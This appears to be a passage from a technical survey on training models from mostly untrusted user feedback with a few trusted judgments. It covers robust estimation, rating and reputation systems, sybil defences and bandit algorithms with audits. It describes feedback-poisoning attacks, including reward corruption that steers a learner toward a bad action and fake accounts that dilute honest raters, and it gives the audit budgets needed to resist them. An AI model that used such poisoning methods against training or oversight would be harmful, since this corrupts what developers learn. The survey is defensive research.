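These limits apply to lists whose length is at most a power of 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked what a learner could achieve with a longer list. They assumed that the honest data are Gaussian with σ = 1 in every direction, and proved that a list of length

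L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

is enough to include an answer within any chosen distance ε of μ. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The length does not depend on d.

The proof works by counting the values that could be the average of the honest data. A value is a candidate if a bell curve centred on it, scaled down to a total weight of α, fits under the distribution of the observed data everywhere. Each point in space belongs to the cell of its nearest candidate, and q_i is the share of candidate i's bell curve that falls in that candidate's cell. The cell contains at least a fraction αq_i of the data. Since the cells don't overlap, the q_i add up to at most 1/α.

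If the candidates are far apart, each q_i is close to 1, so there are only about 1/α candidates. Closer candidates have overlapping bell curves, and many of them can account for the same data. But they cannot overlap completely. Suppose there are l candidates, each at least ε from the others. Chen and colleagues compared their cells with a division of one bell curve into l regions, with probabilities p_i that add up to 1. Each q_i is larger than p_i by a factor of about exp(ε√log(1/p_i)), because the cell contains the matching region plus a margin of width ε/2 around it. If the regions are all equal, p_i is 1/l, and the q_i add up to about exp(ε√log l). That total cannot exceed 1/α, so

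ε√log l ≤ log(1/α), which means l ≤ exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

up to constants. Most of the work in the proof goes into unequal regions.

Lists of this length are also necessary when d is large enough. The attacker puts half of the data in a bell curve around zero. A smaller bell curve of weight α, centred 2ε away, fits almost entirely underneath it, except for a tiny tail. The attacker can use the other half of the data to cover such tails in exponentially many directions at once. Each of those directions then contains a possible honest average, and the list must include something close to each of them.

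Choosing from the list takes about (log L)/ε² trusted forms, because the pairwise comparisons now have to detect differences of size ε, and so the noise of 1/√k must be smaller than ε. The number of forms needed does not depend on d either, while the trusted-only baseline needs d/ε².

### A worked example and its price

To see the sizes involved, set all the unspecified constants to one. Suppose a quarter of the forms are honest, there are 1,000 qualities, and the developer wants an error of 0.5. Then log L is 1.92/0.25, or about 7.7, and the list has about 2,200 answers. Choosing among them takes about 31 trusted forms, and the trusted-only baseline needs 4,000. Other settings give less impressive savings:

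| Clean fraction (α) | Target error (ε) | Trusted forms with user feedback | Trusted forms alone | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31 | 4,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 340 | 4,000 | about 10^37 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 19,000 | 100,000 | about 10^83 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 750,000 | 625,000 | about 10^522 |

In the last row, the trusted-only baseline needs fewer trusted forms than the list method. User feedback reduces the number of trusted forms only if d is larger than log²(1/α)/ε². At α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 this threshold is about 8, so a developer interested in five qualities would do better to average 20 trusted forms. The baseline is also favored when high accuracy is needed, because halving the error takes four times as many trusted forms with the baseline and sixteen times as many with the list method.

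The more serious problem is the quantity of untrusted feedback. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that first finds a small subspace containing nearly all of the honest average and then searches it exhaustively. For fixed α and ε, its running time is polynomial in d. But its guarantee requires a number of untrusted forms of at least

d^(O(log L)) + exp(L)

In the first row's example, the first term is about 10^23 and the second is e^2,180, a number with 947 digits. Even a company with a billion users could never collect either. The theorem shows that 31 trusted forms can contain enough information to replace 4,000, but it doesn't give developers a usable way to replace them.

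The true number may be lower than 31. The argument that turns trusted forms into lists gives a lower limit of log L / log(1/α), or about 6, in high enough dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues posed the open problem of finding the best possible error for semi-verified learning, and part of that problem is finding where the true number lies between 6 and 31.

### Choosing which items to check

In the semi-verified model, the trusted forms are a random sample of honest forms, and the learner does not choose them. An overseer of user feedback can choose what to check. In *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, Black and Ye (2025) studied a learner that sees a large pool of untrusted items and chooses which ones to have checked. Each check, called a *verification query*, reveals only whether the item is honest, so it gives less information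 than an audit.

The benefit depends heavily on the question. Suppose the developer wants to know whether honest complaints are spread evenly over N topics or are at least ε away from even, meaning that at least a fraction ε of them would have to move to another topic to even them out. If the developer receives randomly chosen verified complaints, it needs about √N/ε² of them, no matter how many untrusted complaints it also has.

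A developer who can choose needs far fewer checks, because most complaints say little about the question. The informative ones are pairs on the same topic, since such coincidences are more common when complaints are concentrated. The developer can find coincidences without any help from the overseer and have a random selection of them checked. With m untrusted complaints, where m is at most about N, this takes about

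N / (m × ε⁴ × α²)

checks. Again with constants set to one, take a million topics, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The developer would need 4,000 verified complaints if they came at random. With a pool of a million untrusted complaints, it needs 64 well-chosen checks, and with a pool of 100,000 it needs 640. For pools much smaller than N, Black and Ye proved that no method can use substantially fewer. The method also works against an attacker who adapts the false complaints to the honest ones, at the cost of a factor of log N.

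For a yes-or-no question, choosing which votes to check does not help. Suppose the developer wants to estimate, to within ε, the share of honest users who are satisfied. If half of the votes are false, the attacker can make the pool split evenly between yes and no, whether honest users are evenly split or favor yes by a small margin. The developer can tell these two cases apart only by checking whether yes votes are slightly more likely than no votes to be honest, and each check gives no more information than one toss of a slightly biased coin.

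In general, estimating the share to within ε when a fraction α of votes are honest takes about 1/(ε²α) checks, even with unlimited votes. Checking votes at random until 1/ε² honest ones turn up, then averaging those, takes the same number. For an error of five percentage points and 10% honest votes, the developer needs about 4,000 checks to find 400 honest votes, and the unchecked votes don't improve the estimate. Judging the quality of a single answer looks more like this problem than like the one about topics. Black and Ye leave open whether choosing which votes to check helps with averages in many dimensions, the case closest to the forms.

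### Assumptions that user feedback may break

All of these results assume that the honest data come from one fixed distribution. In a training loop, each new version of the model gets different reactions, so forms about last week's version scatter around last week's average and look to the learner like one more cluster. Pooling feedback over a longer period increases n but also adds outdated clusters.

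The honest forms must also be independent of one another. If a few enthusiasts send hundreds of forms each, or people on a forum copy each other's complaints, the average of a large part of the honest forms can be far from μ, and the σ/√α bound assumes that it isn't. Differences in taste can also cause problems. If honest users fall into several groups with different preferences, the list may contain a good answer for each large group but none for the smaller ones, and the trusted forms then determine which group the model serves.

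Trusted and honest forms must also have the same average. If sincere users share a bias, such as a taste for flattery, the list can contain an accurate estimate of what they like but nothing close to what the overseer wants. Using more trusted data to choose from the list won't fix this.

The small number of trusted forms in the worked example also depends on knowing the exact shape of the honest data. Charikar and colleagues showed that if the honest data are Gaussian but the learner knows only an upper limit on their spread, the attacker can make the whole dataset look like one wide bell curve. The honest forms are hidden inside it as a slightly narrower curve, shifted in almost any direction. With α = 0.25 and 1,000 dimensions, any method then needs at least 499 trusted forms to get the error below about 0.22σ, and this minimum now grows in proportion to the dimension d. The trusted-only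 baseline needs about 20,000 for the same accuracy, so user feedback could still greatly reduce the number of trusted forms needed.

Reward models raise a more basic difficulty, because training one is a prediction problem. The outlier-removal method applies to many such problems, and in some of them a single verified example is enough to pick a good answer. But Charikar and colleagues point out that their guarantee is essentially useless for a linear classifier with the logistic loss. The guaranteed loss is of order 1/√α, which is more than 1, while a classifier that gives every case even odds has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A Bradley–Terry reward model with linear scores uses the same loss, so the guarantee for averages does not carry over to the models that developers train on preferences.

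Finally, the developer needs a lower bound on α. If it assumes that 25% of forms are honest and the true figure is 5%, the honest cluster may be too small to appear on the list. Random checks can provide this bound, and the algorithms of Black and Ye use about 1/α checks to find it. But the bound holds only for the pool the overseer sampled, and an attacker can open more accounts afterwards. To lower α from 0.25 to 0.01, the attacker needs 33 times as many false forms. In the worked example, this raises the number of trusted forms needed only 11-fold, from 31 to 340, but lengthens the list from about 2,200 answers to 10^37.

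## Theory of ratings: finding reliable users with a few ratings of one's own

Each trusted judgment becomes more useful if a developer can trace feedback to accounts. When the overseer finds that an answer is bad, it also learns something about the reliability of everyone who praised that answer, and therefore about the other answers they rated.

Steinhardt and colleagues analyzed how well this idea can work when the dishonest raters do as much damage as possible. In their model, n raters judge m items, such as answers from a chatbot. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and tend to rank the items as the overseer would. The rest may collude, and they know how the reliable raters behave. The overseer rates a few items itself and wants to find the best fraction β of all m items.

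### Grouping raters who agree

The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. An entry is zero if the rater has not rated the item, and nearly all entries are zero. If there are ten million items and each person rates 100 of them at random, two raters have on average 0.001 items in common. Pairs of raters can therefore almost never be compared directly, so the method has to use the pattern of the whole table.

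It does so by constructing a second table, M, whose entries run from 0 to 1 and estimate which items each rater would place among the best. If the estimates were perfect, the reliable raters' rows would all be identical. A block of identical rows has rank 1, the lowest possible, so the method looks for an M of low rank that fits the ratings. It maximises the sum of M_ij × (rater i's rating of item j) under two limits:

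- each row adds up to at most βm
- the nuclear norm of M is at most (2/(αε)) × √(αβnm)

The first limit gives every rater the same number of favorites. Without it, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them only to the best tenth.

The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, substitutes for rank because a computer can optimise it efficiently. Limiting it makes the rows resemble one another, which fills in ratings for items that a rater never saw. This limit is also the only way for liars to affect the honest rows, since every other limit applies to one row at a time. The reliable raters' block has a nuclear norm of √(αβnm), and liars could submit about 1/α shuffled copies of it, so the limit must be at least 1/α times that norm. A further factor of 2/ε, where ε is the error the overseer will accept,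 leaves enough room for the honest rows whatever the liars submit.

At most 1/α separate groups can each contain αn raters, so the overseer has only a few large groups to choose from. It rates some randomly chosen items after the users have finished, so they cannot adapt to its choices. The algorithm then scores each row of M by how highly the overseer rated that row's favorites, averages the αn best rows, and randomly rounds the average to a definite set of items. It does not need to determine which users are honest, because a liar whose favorites do well on a random sample probably has other good favorites that the overseer can use.

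### A thousand ratings for the overseer, millions for each user

On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the chosen items are on average at most about ε worse than the true best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with as many raters as items, this takes

1/(βε²) ratings by the overseer and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings by each user

With β = 0.1, α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the overseer rates about 1,000 items and each user rates about 3.7 million. Neither number depends on the total number of items.

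The overseer therefore has to rate far fewer items than in the trusted-only baseline, which requires rating nearly all of them because the model assumes no connection between the quality of one item and another. The number of ratings the overseer supplies is also close to the minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that when α is at most β, any method needs at least about 1/(βε²) trusted ratings.

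The number of ratings required from each user is impractically large, and probably larger than necessary. The hoped-for rate is log(1/α) / (min(α, β) × ε²), which would be about 1,200 ratings per user in the example, but nobody has proved that it is achievable. Noise among the reliable raters increases the number of ratings needed. If each gives the correct yes-or-no verdict only 60% of the time, the guaranteed bound on the error is three times what it would be with raters whose average ratings match the overseer's exactly. To compensate, ε must be three times smaller, which multiplies the number of ratings needed from users by 81 and from the overseer by 9.

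Chatbot feedback also fits the model badly. In the model, the developer assigns items to raters at random, but real users choose what to rate. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so the developer would have to show the same answers to many people or treat whole categories of answers as items. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items, so it may not protect against an attacker who cares about only one. If the method selects a million items with ε = 0.1, as many as 100,000 could be worthless.

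### Very small honest minorities

Users can get by with very few ratings each if there are enough users. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered m items that are either good or bad. Each user rates r of them, chosen at random, and a reliable user gets each one wrong with probability p. A fixed number of trusted values, independent of m, is then enough to classify nearly all the items, as long as

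α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If reliable users make no errors, the threshold is 2^−r. With ten ratings each (r = 10), it is 1/1024, so more than 99.9% of the users could be liars. The threshold rises to 1/357 if reliable users have an error rate of 10%, and to about 1/6 if the rate is 40%.

The method is easiest to follow for r = 2 with no errors. Everyone who rated both of two items, x and y, gave one of four possible pairs of verdicts. The share who gave the true pair is at least α, which is more than a quarter. The four shares add up to 1, so at least one pair has a share of a quarter or less, and that pair must be false. If it is "x good, y bad", then x being good implies that y is good, and y being bad implies that x is bad.

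For every other item, one of x's two possible values gives an implication of this kind. One of those values, called the informative value of x, must therefore settle at least half of the other items. The algorithm guesses that every item has its *uninformative* value, and the overseer checks a random sample. If all the checks match the guess, it is right for nearly every item. If one doesn't, the overseer has found an item with its informative value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats this on the remaining items.

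For larger r, the algorithm reduces sets of r items to sets of r − 1, and so on down. This reduction makes the number of trusted values grow roughly as 4^r/ε, where ε is now the share of items that may be wrong. A slower algorithm needs only about r × log(1/ε)/ε. For 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and other logarithms, the requirements are:

| Ratings per user (r) | Clean fraction must exceed | Users needed | Trusted values, fast algorithm | Trusted values, slow algorithm |
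|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10^6 | 160 | 46 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10^9 | 640 | 69 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10^15 | 10,000 | 115 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10^30 | 10 million | 230 |

An overseer working alone could check 800 items and toss a coin for the rest, which would also leave about 10% wrong. The fast algorithm does worse than this baseline when r is 4 or more. The slow one always does better, but the number of users has to grow like m^r because every set of r items needs its own raters. Even the first row is optimistic. If α is 0.3, the algorithm must distinguish a 30% share from a 25% share for each of about 500,000 pairs of items. That takes hundreds of raters per pair, or hundreds of millions in total.

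Below the threshold, no number of users is enough. Suppose α is exactly 1/(2 − 2p)^r and consider any set of r items. A reliable user reports the true pattern of verdicts with probability (1 − p)^r, and any other pattern is at most as likely. Reliable users who report the true pattern therefore make up a share of

α × (1 − p)^r = 1/2^r

of all users, and no other pattern gets a larger share from reliable users. The liars can now choose their reports to bring every pattern up to exactly 1/2^r. The total they have to add is 1 − α, which is exactly their share of the users. All 2^r patterns are then equally common, whichever items are good, so the data carry no information at all. With r = 2 and no errors, for instance, a quarter of the users report the truth, and the liars divide themselves equally among the three false patterns. If α is lower still, the liars have even more freedom to do this.

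Above the threshold, the trusted values determine whose opinion the algorithm recovers. Meister and Valiant imagine a market survey in which students are a minority and are not labeled as students. A company could hire a few students to rate some randomly chosen products, then recover what students in general think of the rest. A developer could use the same approach to learn what doctors think of medical answers, without knowing which users are doctors.

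### Testing workers with known answers

These two methods sort a fixed collection of items, but a developer usually wants a rule that also works on new ones. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies how to learn a yes-or-no classifier from a crowd of mostly hostile workers. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, each with an error rate of at most η on every item.

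When several workers label the same item, at least (1 − η)α of the crowd should get it right, so at most 1 − (1 − η)α can agree on a false answer. An answer with a larger majority must be correct. Otherwise, the overseer labels the item and the developer removes every worker who got it wrong. These checks remove liars who often answer incorrectly, and liars who answer correctly provide useful labels.

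With α = 0.3 and η = 0.01, the cutoff is about 70%. In one experiment, more than 60% of people wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A 60% majority is below the cutoff, so the question would go to the overseer. Each such check removes at least (1 − η)α of the remaining workers but only about 1% of the reliable ones. The reliable share rises from 30% to at least 42% after one check and to about 72% after a second. An ordinary majority vote then works on most questions.

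The number of trusted labels depends on α but not on the complexity of the classifier, whereas the trusted-only baseline needs more labels for more complex classifiers. Unlike the results on lists of answers, this one holds for any distribution of items. But it requires η to be below α/16, or about 2% when α is 0.3. Such a low η is plausible for questions of fact but not of taste. The developer must also put the test questions to every worker it keeps, which is easier with paid annotators than with users who occasionally send a thumbs-up.

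### Reputation that builds up

A developer who cannot test every user in advance can learn whom to trust from ordinary use. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a setting in which N users take part in T interactions. Two users meet, or one user meets a resource such as a film, and a protocol decides whether they should interact. If they do, each user involved receives a payoff between −1 and 1 and reports it. Some users lie, and the payoffs are so noisy that a single report is weak evidence.

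For any group H of users who follow the protocol, the benchmark is the payoff they would have received by interacting with each other and with nobody else. The group's regret is its shortfall from this benchmark. Christiano's protocol keeps the regret of every such group, at the same time, to at most about

N^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The protocol keeps a table of trust between every pair of users, which begins with everyone trusting everyone. After each report, a learning algorithm slightly raises some entries and lowers others. The algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed change to the table in hindsight. For any group H, one such change is to raise trust within H and lower H's trust in outsiders. If H were doing much worse than its benchmark, that change would have helped a great deal, which the algorithm's guarantee rules out. The algorithm doesn't need to know who is in H, so the argument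 covers every group at once, and groups with incompatible tastes can share one system.

An honest user's average loss is guaranteed to be small only after many interactions. If each user has q interactions, an honest user loses at most about 1/(α × q^(1/3)) per interaction. With α = 0.3, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 37,000 interactions per user.

No protocol can guarantee a regret below the order of √(NT). To prove this, Christiano lets a fair coin decide every payoff, so all strategies earn zero on average. In hindsight, though, one can pick out a group whose members happened to do well with each other. Each member has about T/N interactions and a surplus of about √(T/N), which adds up to about √(NT) for the group. The guarantee covers every group, including this one, so the regret must be at least that large. Christiano expects a better protocol could reach this limit, which would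 cut the 37,000 interactions to about 1,100.

An overseer can join such a system as one more honest member. The overseer and the users who share its standards form one of the groups that the guarantee covers, and the developer can use the trust the protocol assigns on the overseer's behalf. The protocol does not need to identify the overseer or give it special status. However, the guarantee applies to the group's total, so in a group of 300,000 people, the overseer could receive terrible recommendations throughout without noticeably affecting that total.

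### The price of finding one's group

Two years later, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) made it easier to see what a user gains from other people's reports. Each user chooses among M "experts", which could be people, models or decision rules. After each choice, the user learns how well every expert would have done and may share this with others. The total regret of any honest group is at most of order √(T × (log M + N)).

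A user who ignores everyone else and chooses among M experts has a regret of about √(q log M) after q decisions, which corresponds to the trusted-only baseline. Sharing reduces the average regret in a large honest group to about √(q log(1/α)), where α is the group's share of all users and is less than half. With a million experts and α = 0.3, log M is 13.8 and log(1/α) is 1.2, so an average member needs about one eleventh as many decisions to reach the same accuracy. With α = 0.01, the member needs a third as many.

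The algorithm gets this result by having each expert learn which users to advise. An expert gains weight when its advice beats the system's overall choice, so it stops advising users whose reports rate its advice poorly. Manipulators can make an expert stop advising them, but they cannot easily make it stop advising honest users. The remaining log(1/α) term comes from finding out which of about 1/α groups a user belongs to.

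Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found the same quantity in a bound that covers an individual user. They studied recommenders whose predictions are a weighted mixture of two models, one that fits the honest data and one that fits the fake data. The honest model starts with a weight of α. Each time the user rates something, the weight shifts toward whichever model predicted that rating better. The system does not need to know which data are fake. After k ratings of one's own, the average distortion of the predictions is at most

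ln(1/α) / k

The distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. For a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time, 21 ratings are enough to keep accuracy at 75% or better if 10% of the data are fake. About 140 are enough if half the data are fake, and about 920 if 99% are.

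An overseer could supply those ratings. But the bound compares the system with one trained on honest data alone, so it shows that manipulation does little harm, but it does not show that using the users' data beats the trusted-only baseline. The bound is also an average over items and does not protect any particular one. It does not apply to nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend whatever the most similar users liked. In tests with fake ratings added to Netflix data, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour method was far above the bound, while the distortion of two methods the theory covers stayed below it.

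Christiano's *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016) proposed a practical system along these lines. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a model learns to predict the moderator's verdict on the rest, partly from users' votes. Votes serve as evidence of what the moderator would think, and the model can learn to ignore users whose votes don't help predict it.

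### What cheap accounts do to the guarantees

All these results depend on the fraction of accounts that are reliable, which an attacker can lower by opening new accounts. Suppose that 30% of accounts are reliable and an attacker opens two new ones for every existing account. The reliable fraction falls to 10%, even if no honest user leaves. In the low-rank method, the number of ratings each user must provide rises 27-fold, from 3.7 million to 100 million. In the method of Meister and Valiant, each user must provide at least four ratings instead of two, so the number of users grows like m⁴ instead of m². The bound of Yan and Van Roy worsens least, because ln(1/α) rises only from 1.2 to 2.3, and the overseer can compensate with about twice as many ratings. Christiano acknowledges that the 2014 bounds are too loose to discourage attackers from opening fake accounts.

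Recommendation systems are especially exposed to attack because only a small fraction of users rate any one item. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that this sparsity amplifies the effect of malicious voters. An attacker has to outnumber only the users who rate the item, not the whole user base.

### Influence that users must earn

One defence is to give new accounts almost no influence until they have been useful. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* does this for a single target user, who could be the overseer. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed its prediction for the target. When the target later rates the item, the system credits the rater if the change reduced the error and debits them if it increased the error. A rater's next rating can do no more harm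 than their accumulated credit plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c net damage in total.

This protection makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers contribute. The information lost is of order log(n/c) per honest rater, and Resnick and Sami proved that every system with the same protection loses about as much, because an informed rater looks like a lucky guesser until there are many ratings to go on. Since the loss is logarithmic, it grows fairly slowly with the number of fake accounts the system must withstand. With c = 1, preparing for a billion fakes instead of a million raises the loss by half. But the loss has no upper limit, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fakes.

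Another weakness is that the accounting covers only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker may be able to mislead the system about later ratings without losing credit. A further weakness is that raters earn credit only on items that the target also rates. If the overseer judges a thousand answers out of a million, most honest users will never have rated one of them and will stay at the minimum.

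*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, gets around the limit on fake accounts by assuming that a few enthusiasts among the honest users cast a large share of the votes in any system of this type. Let D be the smallest number of like-minded honest users who together have voted for, say, 60% of the good items. D was small in the data that Yu and colleagues examined.

DSybil builds up trust separately for each person it serves, and every other account starts with zero. It may recommend any item whose voters' combined trust reaches a threshold. If none does, it picks an item at random. When the person reports that a recommendation was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it. When a randomly picked item turns out to be good, DSybil doubles its voters' trust, and voters with no trust share a small fixed amount. Voters gain nothing from a good item that had already reached the threshold,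 which stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for things that are already popular.

Over any length of time, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order D × log M, where M is now the largest number of fake votes on any one item. The logarithmic factor in the exact bound is 22 when M is a million and 36 when M is ten billion. In simulations with a year of data from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, each story had up to ten billion fake votes against an average of 1,239 honest ones. About 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad, or 4% if the person had used it for a month before the attack began.

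This does not contradict the impossibility result. DSybil allows unlimited fake accounts over time, but its loss still grows with the number that can vote on one item. It also needs the person to report on every recommendation they follow, so an overseer would have to supply a long series of trusted judgments. And it is designed to find some good items, not to judge all of them. That would be enough for choosing good training examples, but it would give a developer little help in determining whether a particular answer is bad.

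### Costs and vouching

To limit M, a developer has to make accounts or votes require money or effort. Yu and colleagues find problems with the usual options. Checking passports or credit cards, or charging fees, raises privacy concerns and drives users away. Text-message codes fail against anyone with access to cheap phone numbers. An attacker can copy a visual puzzle to another website and have its visitors solve it. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring each voting account to do one minute of computing per week once an item has attracted a suspicious number of votes. Ten billion votes would then require about a million computers, which a large network of hacked machines could supply.

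Honest users have to do these tasks too, and in older schemes their total work rose in proportion to the attacker's. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* describes a scheme in which honest users do computing work at a rate of order √(AJ) + J, where A is the attacker's rate of work and J is the rate at which honest users join. If the attacker does a million units of work a day and 100 honest users join each day, the honest users do about 10,000 units a day. Christiano suggests refundable deposits instead. Before each interaction, a new user would deposit enough money to cover the worst damage they could do, which keeps attackers out but also requires a deposit from every honest newcomer.

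Vouching relies on relationships that are hard to fake. *Solidago* (2022), a system for scoring items from users' comparisons, starts with a set of trusted users and spreads trust through the people they vouch for. Vouch, described in It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, can automatically close code contributions from people nobody has vouched for, and software projects can share their lists. Because the main aim is to stop low-effort contributions, its creators see no reason to make it hard to get vouched for, so a patient attacker would have little trouble getting in.

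Stricter systems analyse the whole social network. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them to each other, but linking them to honest people requires deceiving those people one at a time. If there are g such links, the best methods accept at most about g fake accounts, and Yu and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can do better. This limit may be too weak for a rating system. If each person has ten friends and the attacker takes over one honest account in a thousand, g is 1% of the number of users, and a typical item may get only that many honest votes. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* adds that many of these methods miss a simple type of attack that has occurred in real online systems.

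Even a perfect defence of this type would show only that each account belongs to a different person. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needs only one account, whose owner may have many real friends, so it could get past such a defence.

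## Online learning theory: occasional audits of a stream of feedback

A real person with one account can still send false feedback, so a developer has to keep checking the feedback itself while the model is in use. The number of checks needed depends on how the learner chooses what to show users, because users can only rate what they see.

The simplest mathematical model of learning during use is the *multi-armed bandit*. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for that action only. An action could be a style of answer or one of several versions of a model, and the reward could be a user's rating. As in continual training, a model that stops giving candid answers also stops receiving ratings of them. Each action's average reward is fixed but unknown to the learner. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with choosing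 the best action every time.

A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds a bonus to each action's average rating and chooses the action with the highest total. In round t, the bonus for an action that the learner has tried N times is √(8 log t / N), so rarely tried actions get another chance. If the feedback is honest, the regret is at most of order

Σ log T / Δ_i

where Δ_i is the gap between the average rewards of the best action and action i, and the sum runs over all the other actions. Suppose there are a million rounds and five actions, and the best action beats each of the others by 0.1. With constants set to one, as in all the worked figures below unless stated otherwise, the regret is about 550. A learner that always chose a wrong action would lose 100,000.

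### A few hundred false ratings

An efficient learner soon stops trying actions that look bad, and an attacker can exploit this. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees each choice and its reward and can then change the reward. To promote a bad action, the attacker leaves that action's rewards alone and changes the reward of every other action to zero.

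The promoted action now looks best, so the learner tries each of the others only about log T times. Those are the only rounds in which the attacker has to do anything. If the promoted action has an average reward of μ, the attack takes a number of false ratings of order

(K − 1) × log T / μ²

With μ = 0.5, this is about 220 false ratings in a million rounds. The learner chooses the bad action in almost all the other rounds.

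Much smaller attacks fail against UCB. Whatever ratings it receives, UCB tries every action at least log(t/2) times by round t, once t is large enough. Rangi and colleagues used this to prove that an attacker whose total corruption grows more slowly than log T cannot make UCB choose a bad action in a constant share of the rounds.

### Undoing the attack with audits

Suppose the overseer can audit a round to show the learner the true reward. Rangi and colleagues proved that on the order of log T audits are necessary and sufficient to restore regret of order log T, however much feedback the attacker corrupts.

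Fewer audits are not enough because an attacker can change every unaudited reward to zero, which leaves the learner with only the audits to learn from. After m audits, the chance that it still prefers a wrong action is at least about e^(−mI), where I measures how much information one audit gives about which action is best. A learner that prefers a wrong action can lose reward in every remaining round, so the expected loss over T rounds is of order T × e^(−mI). Reducing that to order log T takes roughly (log T)/I audits.

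The simplest algorithm that achieves this is a version of *explore-then-commit*. The learner tries the actions and has every trial audited until its chance of being wrong about the best action is at most 1/T. It then chooses that action in every remaining round. The expected number of audits is of order Σ log T / Δ_i². In the example with five actions, this is about 5,500 audits, and the learner ignores feedback in the other 994,500 or so rounds.

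A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration with ordinary use, but it also discards every unaudited reward. It keeps auditing an action until the number of audits exceeds 1,200 × log T divided by the square of the estimated gap. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the threshold is about 1.7 million audits, so the algorithm would audit every round.

Both algorithms are therefore versions of the trusted-only baseline. No algorithm can beat that baseline against an attacker who erases all the information in the unaudited feedback. But when users are mostly honest, they waste the users' feedback, and plain UCB would reach the same order of regret without any audits.

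### A fixed audit budget

A developer usually has a budget of B audits and cannot simply continue until the best action is clear. For this case, Rangi and colleagues proved that an attacker with unlimited corruption can force a regret of at least order

T × √(K/B)

With a million rounds, five actions and 10,000 audits, this is about 22,000, or about 3,000 with the constants from their proof. It seems to contradict the earlier result, in which 5,500 audits were enough to reduce the regret to about 550. The difference lies in the gap between the actions. The log T result holds the gap fixed and lets the number of audits grow as large as that gap requires. The budget result fixes the number of audits first and then considers the worst possible gap:

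| Gap between the best action and the rest | Audits needed to find the best action | Loss from choosing wrongly in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,500 | 100,000 |
| 0.022 | 110,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 55 million | 1,000 |

A budget of 10,000 audits is enough to detect a gap of 0.1. It is far too small to detect a gap of 0.001, but a wrong choice then adds little regret. The worst case is a gap of about √(K/B), which is just too small to detect within the budget but still large enough for wrong choices to add substantial regret.

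*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) found the same kind of threshold for teams of learners that share information. Once the team has about K × log(·)/Δ² verified observations, where Δ is the smallest gap and the logarithm grows slowly with the size of the problem, its regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. In simulations with 20 actions, 10,000 rounds and heavy corruption, regret dropped sharply when the verification budget crossed this threshold. Here too, only verified observations provide the evidence that settles the choice.

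Audits alone achieve the best possible order of regret in the worst case. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the best achievable regret for learners that may see the reward in only m of their rounds as order T × √(K/m). With m = B, this matches the lower bound of Rangi and colleagues, so user feedback can improve worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

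Past some point, additional audits lose more reward than they save. If each audit counts as one unit of lost reward, regret plus the number of audits over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

### Using the ratings within a band

User feedback can help if C, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards, is also limited. Secure-BARBAR, also by Rangi and colleagues, builds on an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues that withstands limited corruption without audits.

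Secure-BARBAR divides its budget equally, so that each action has B/K audits, and computes an audited average for each action. It then works in stages. During a stage it chooses actions at random, trying those with small estimated gaps more often, and at the end it computes each action's average rating for that stage alone. It accepts this average only if it lies within a band around the audited average, with half-width

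Δ/16 + √( ln(2/β) / (2B/K) )

Here Δ is the action's gap as estimated in the previous stage, and β is the accepted chance that an audited average is misleading. If the users' average is outside the band, the algorithm uses the nearest edge of the band instead.

With 10,000 audits, five actions and β = 0.05, the second term is 0.030. Suppose an action's audited average is 0.70 and the first term is negligible. If users give the action an average of 0.715, the algorithm uses 0.715. If attackers raise the users' average to 0.95, the algorithm uses 0.73. As long as the true average is also within 0.030 of the audited one, no attack can move the estimate more than 0.06 from the truth. Honest ratings can make the estimate much more precise than 2,000 audits per action could.

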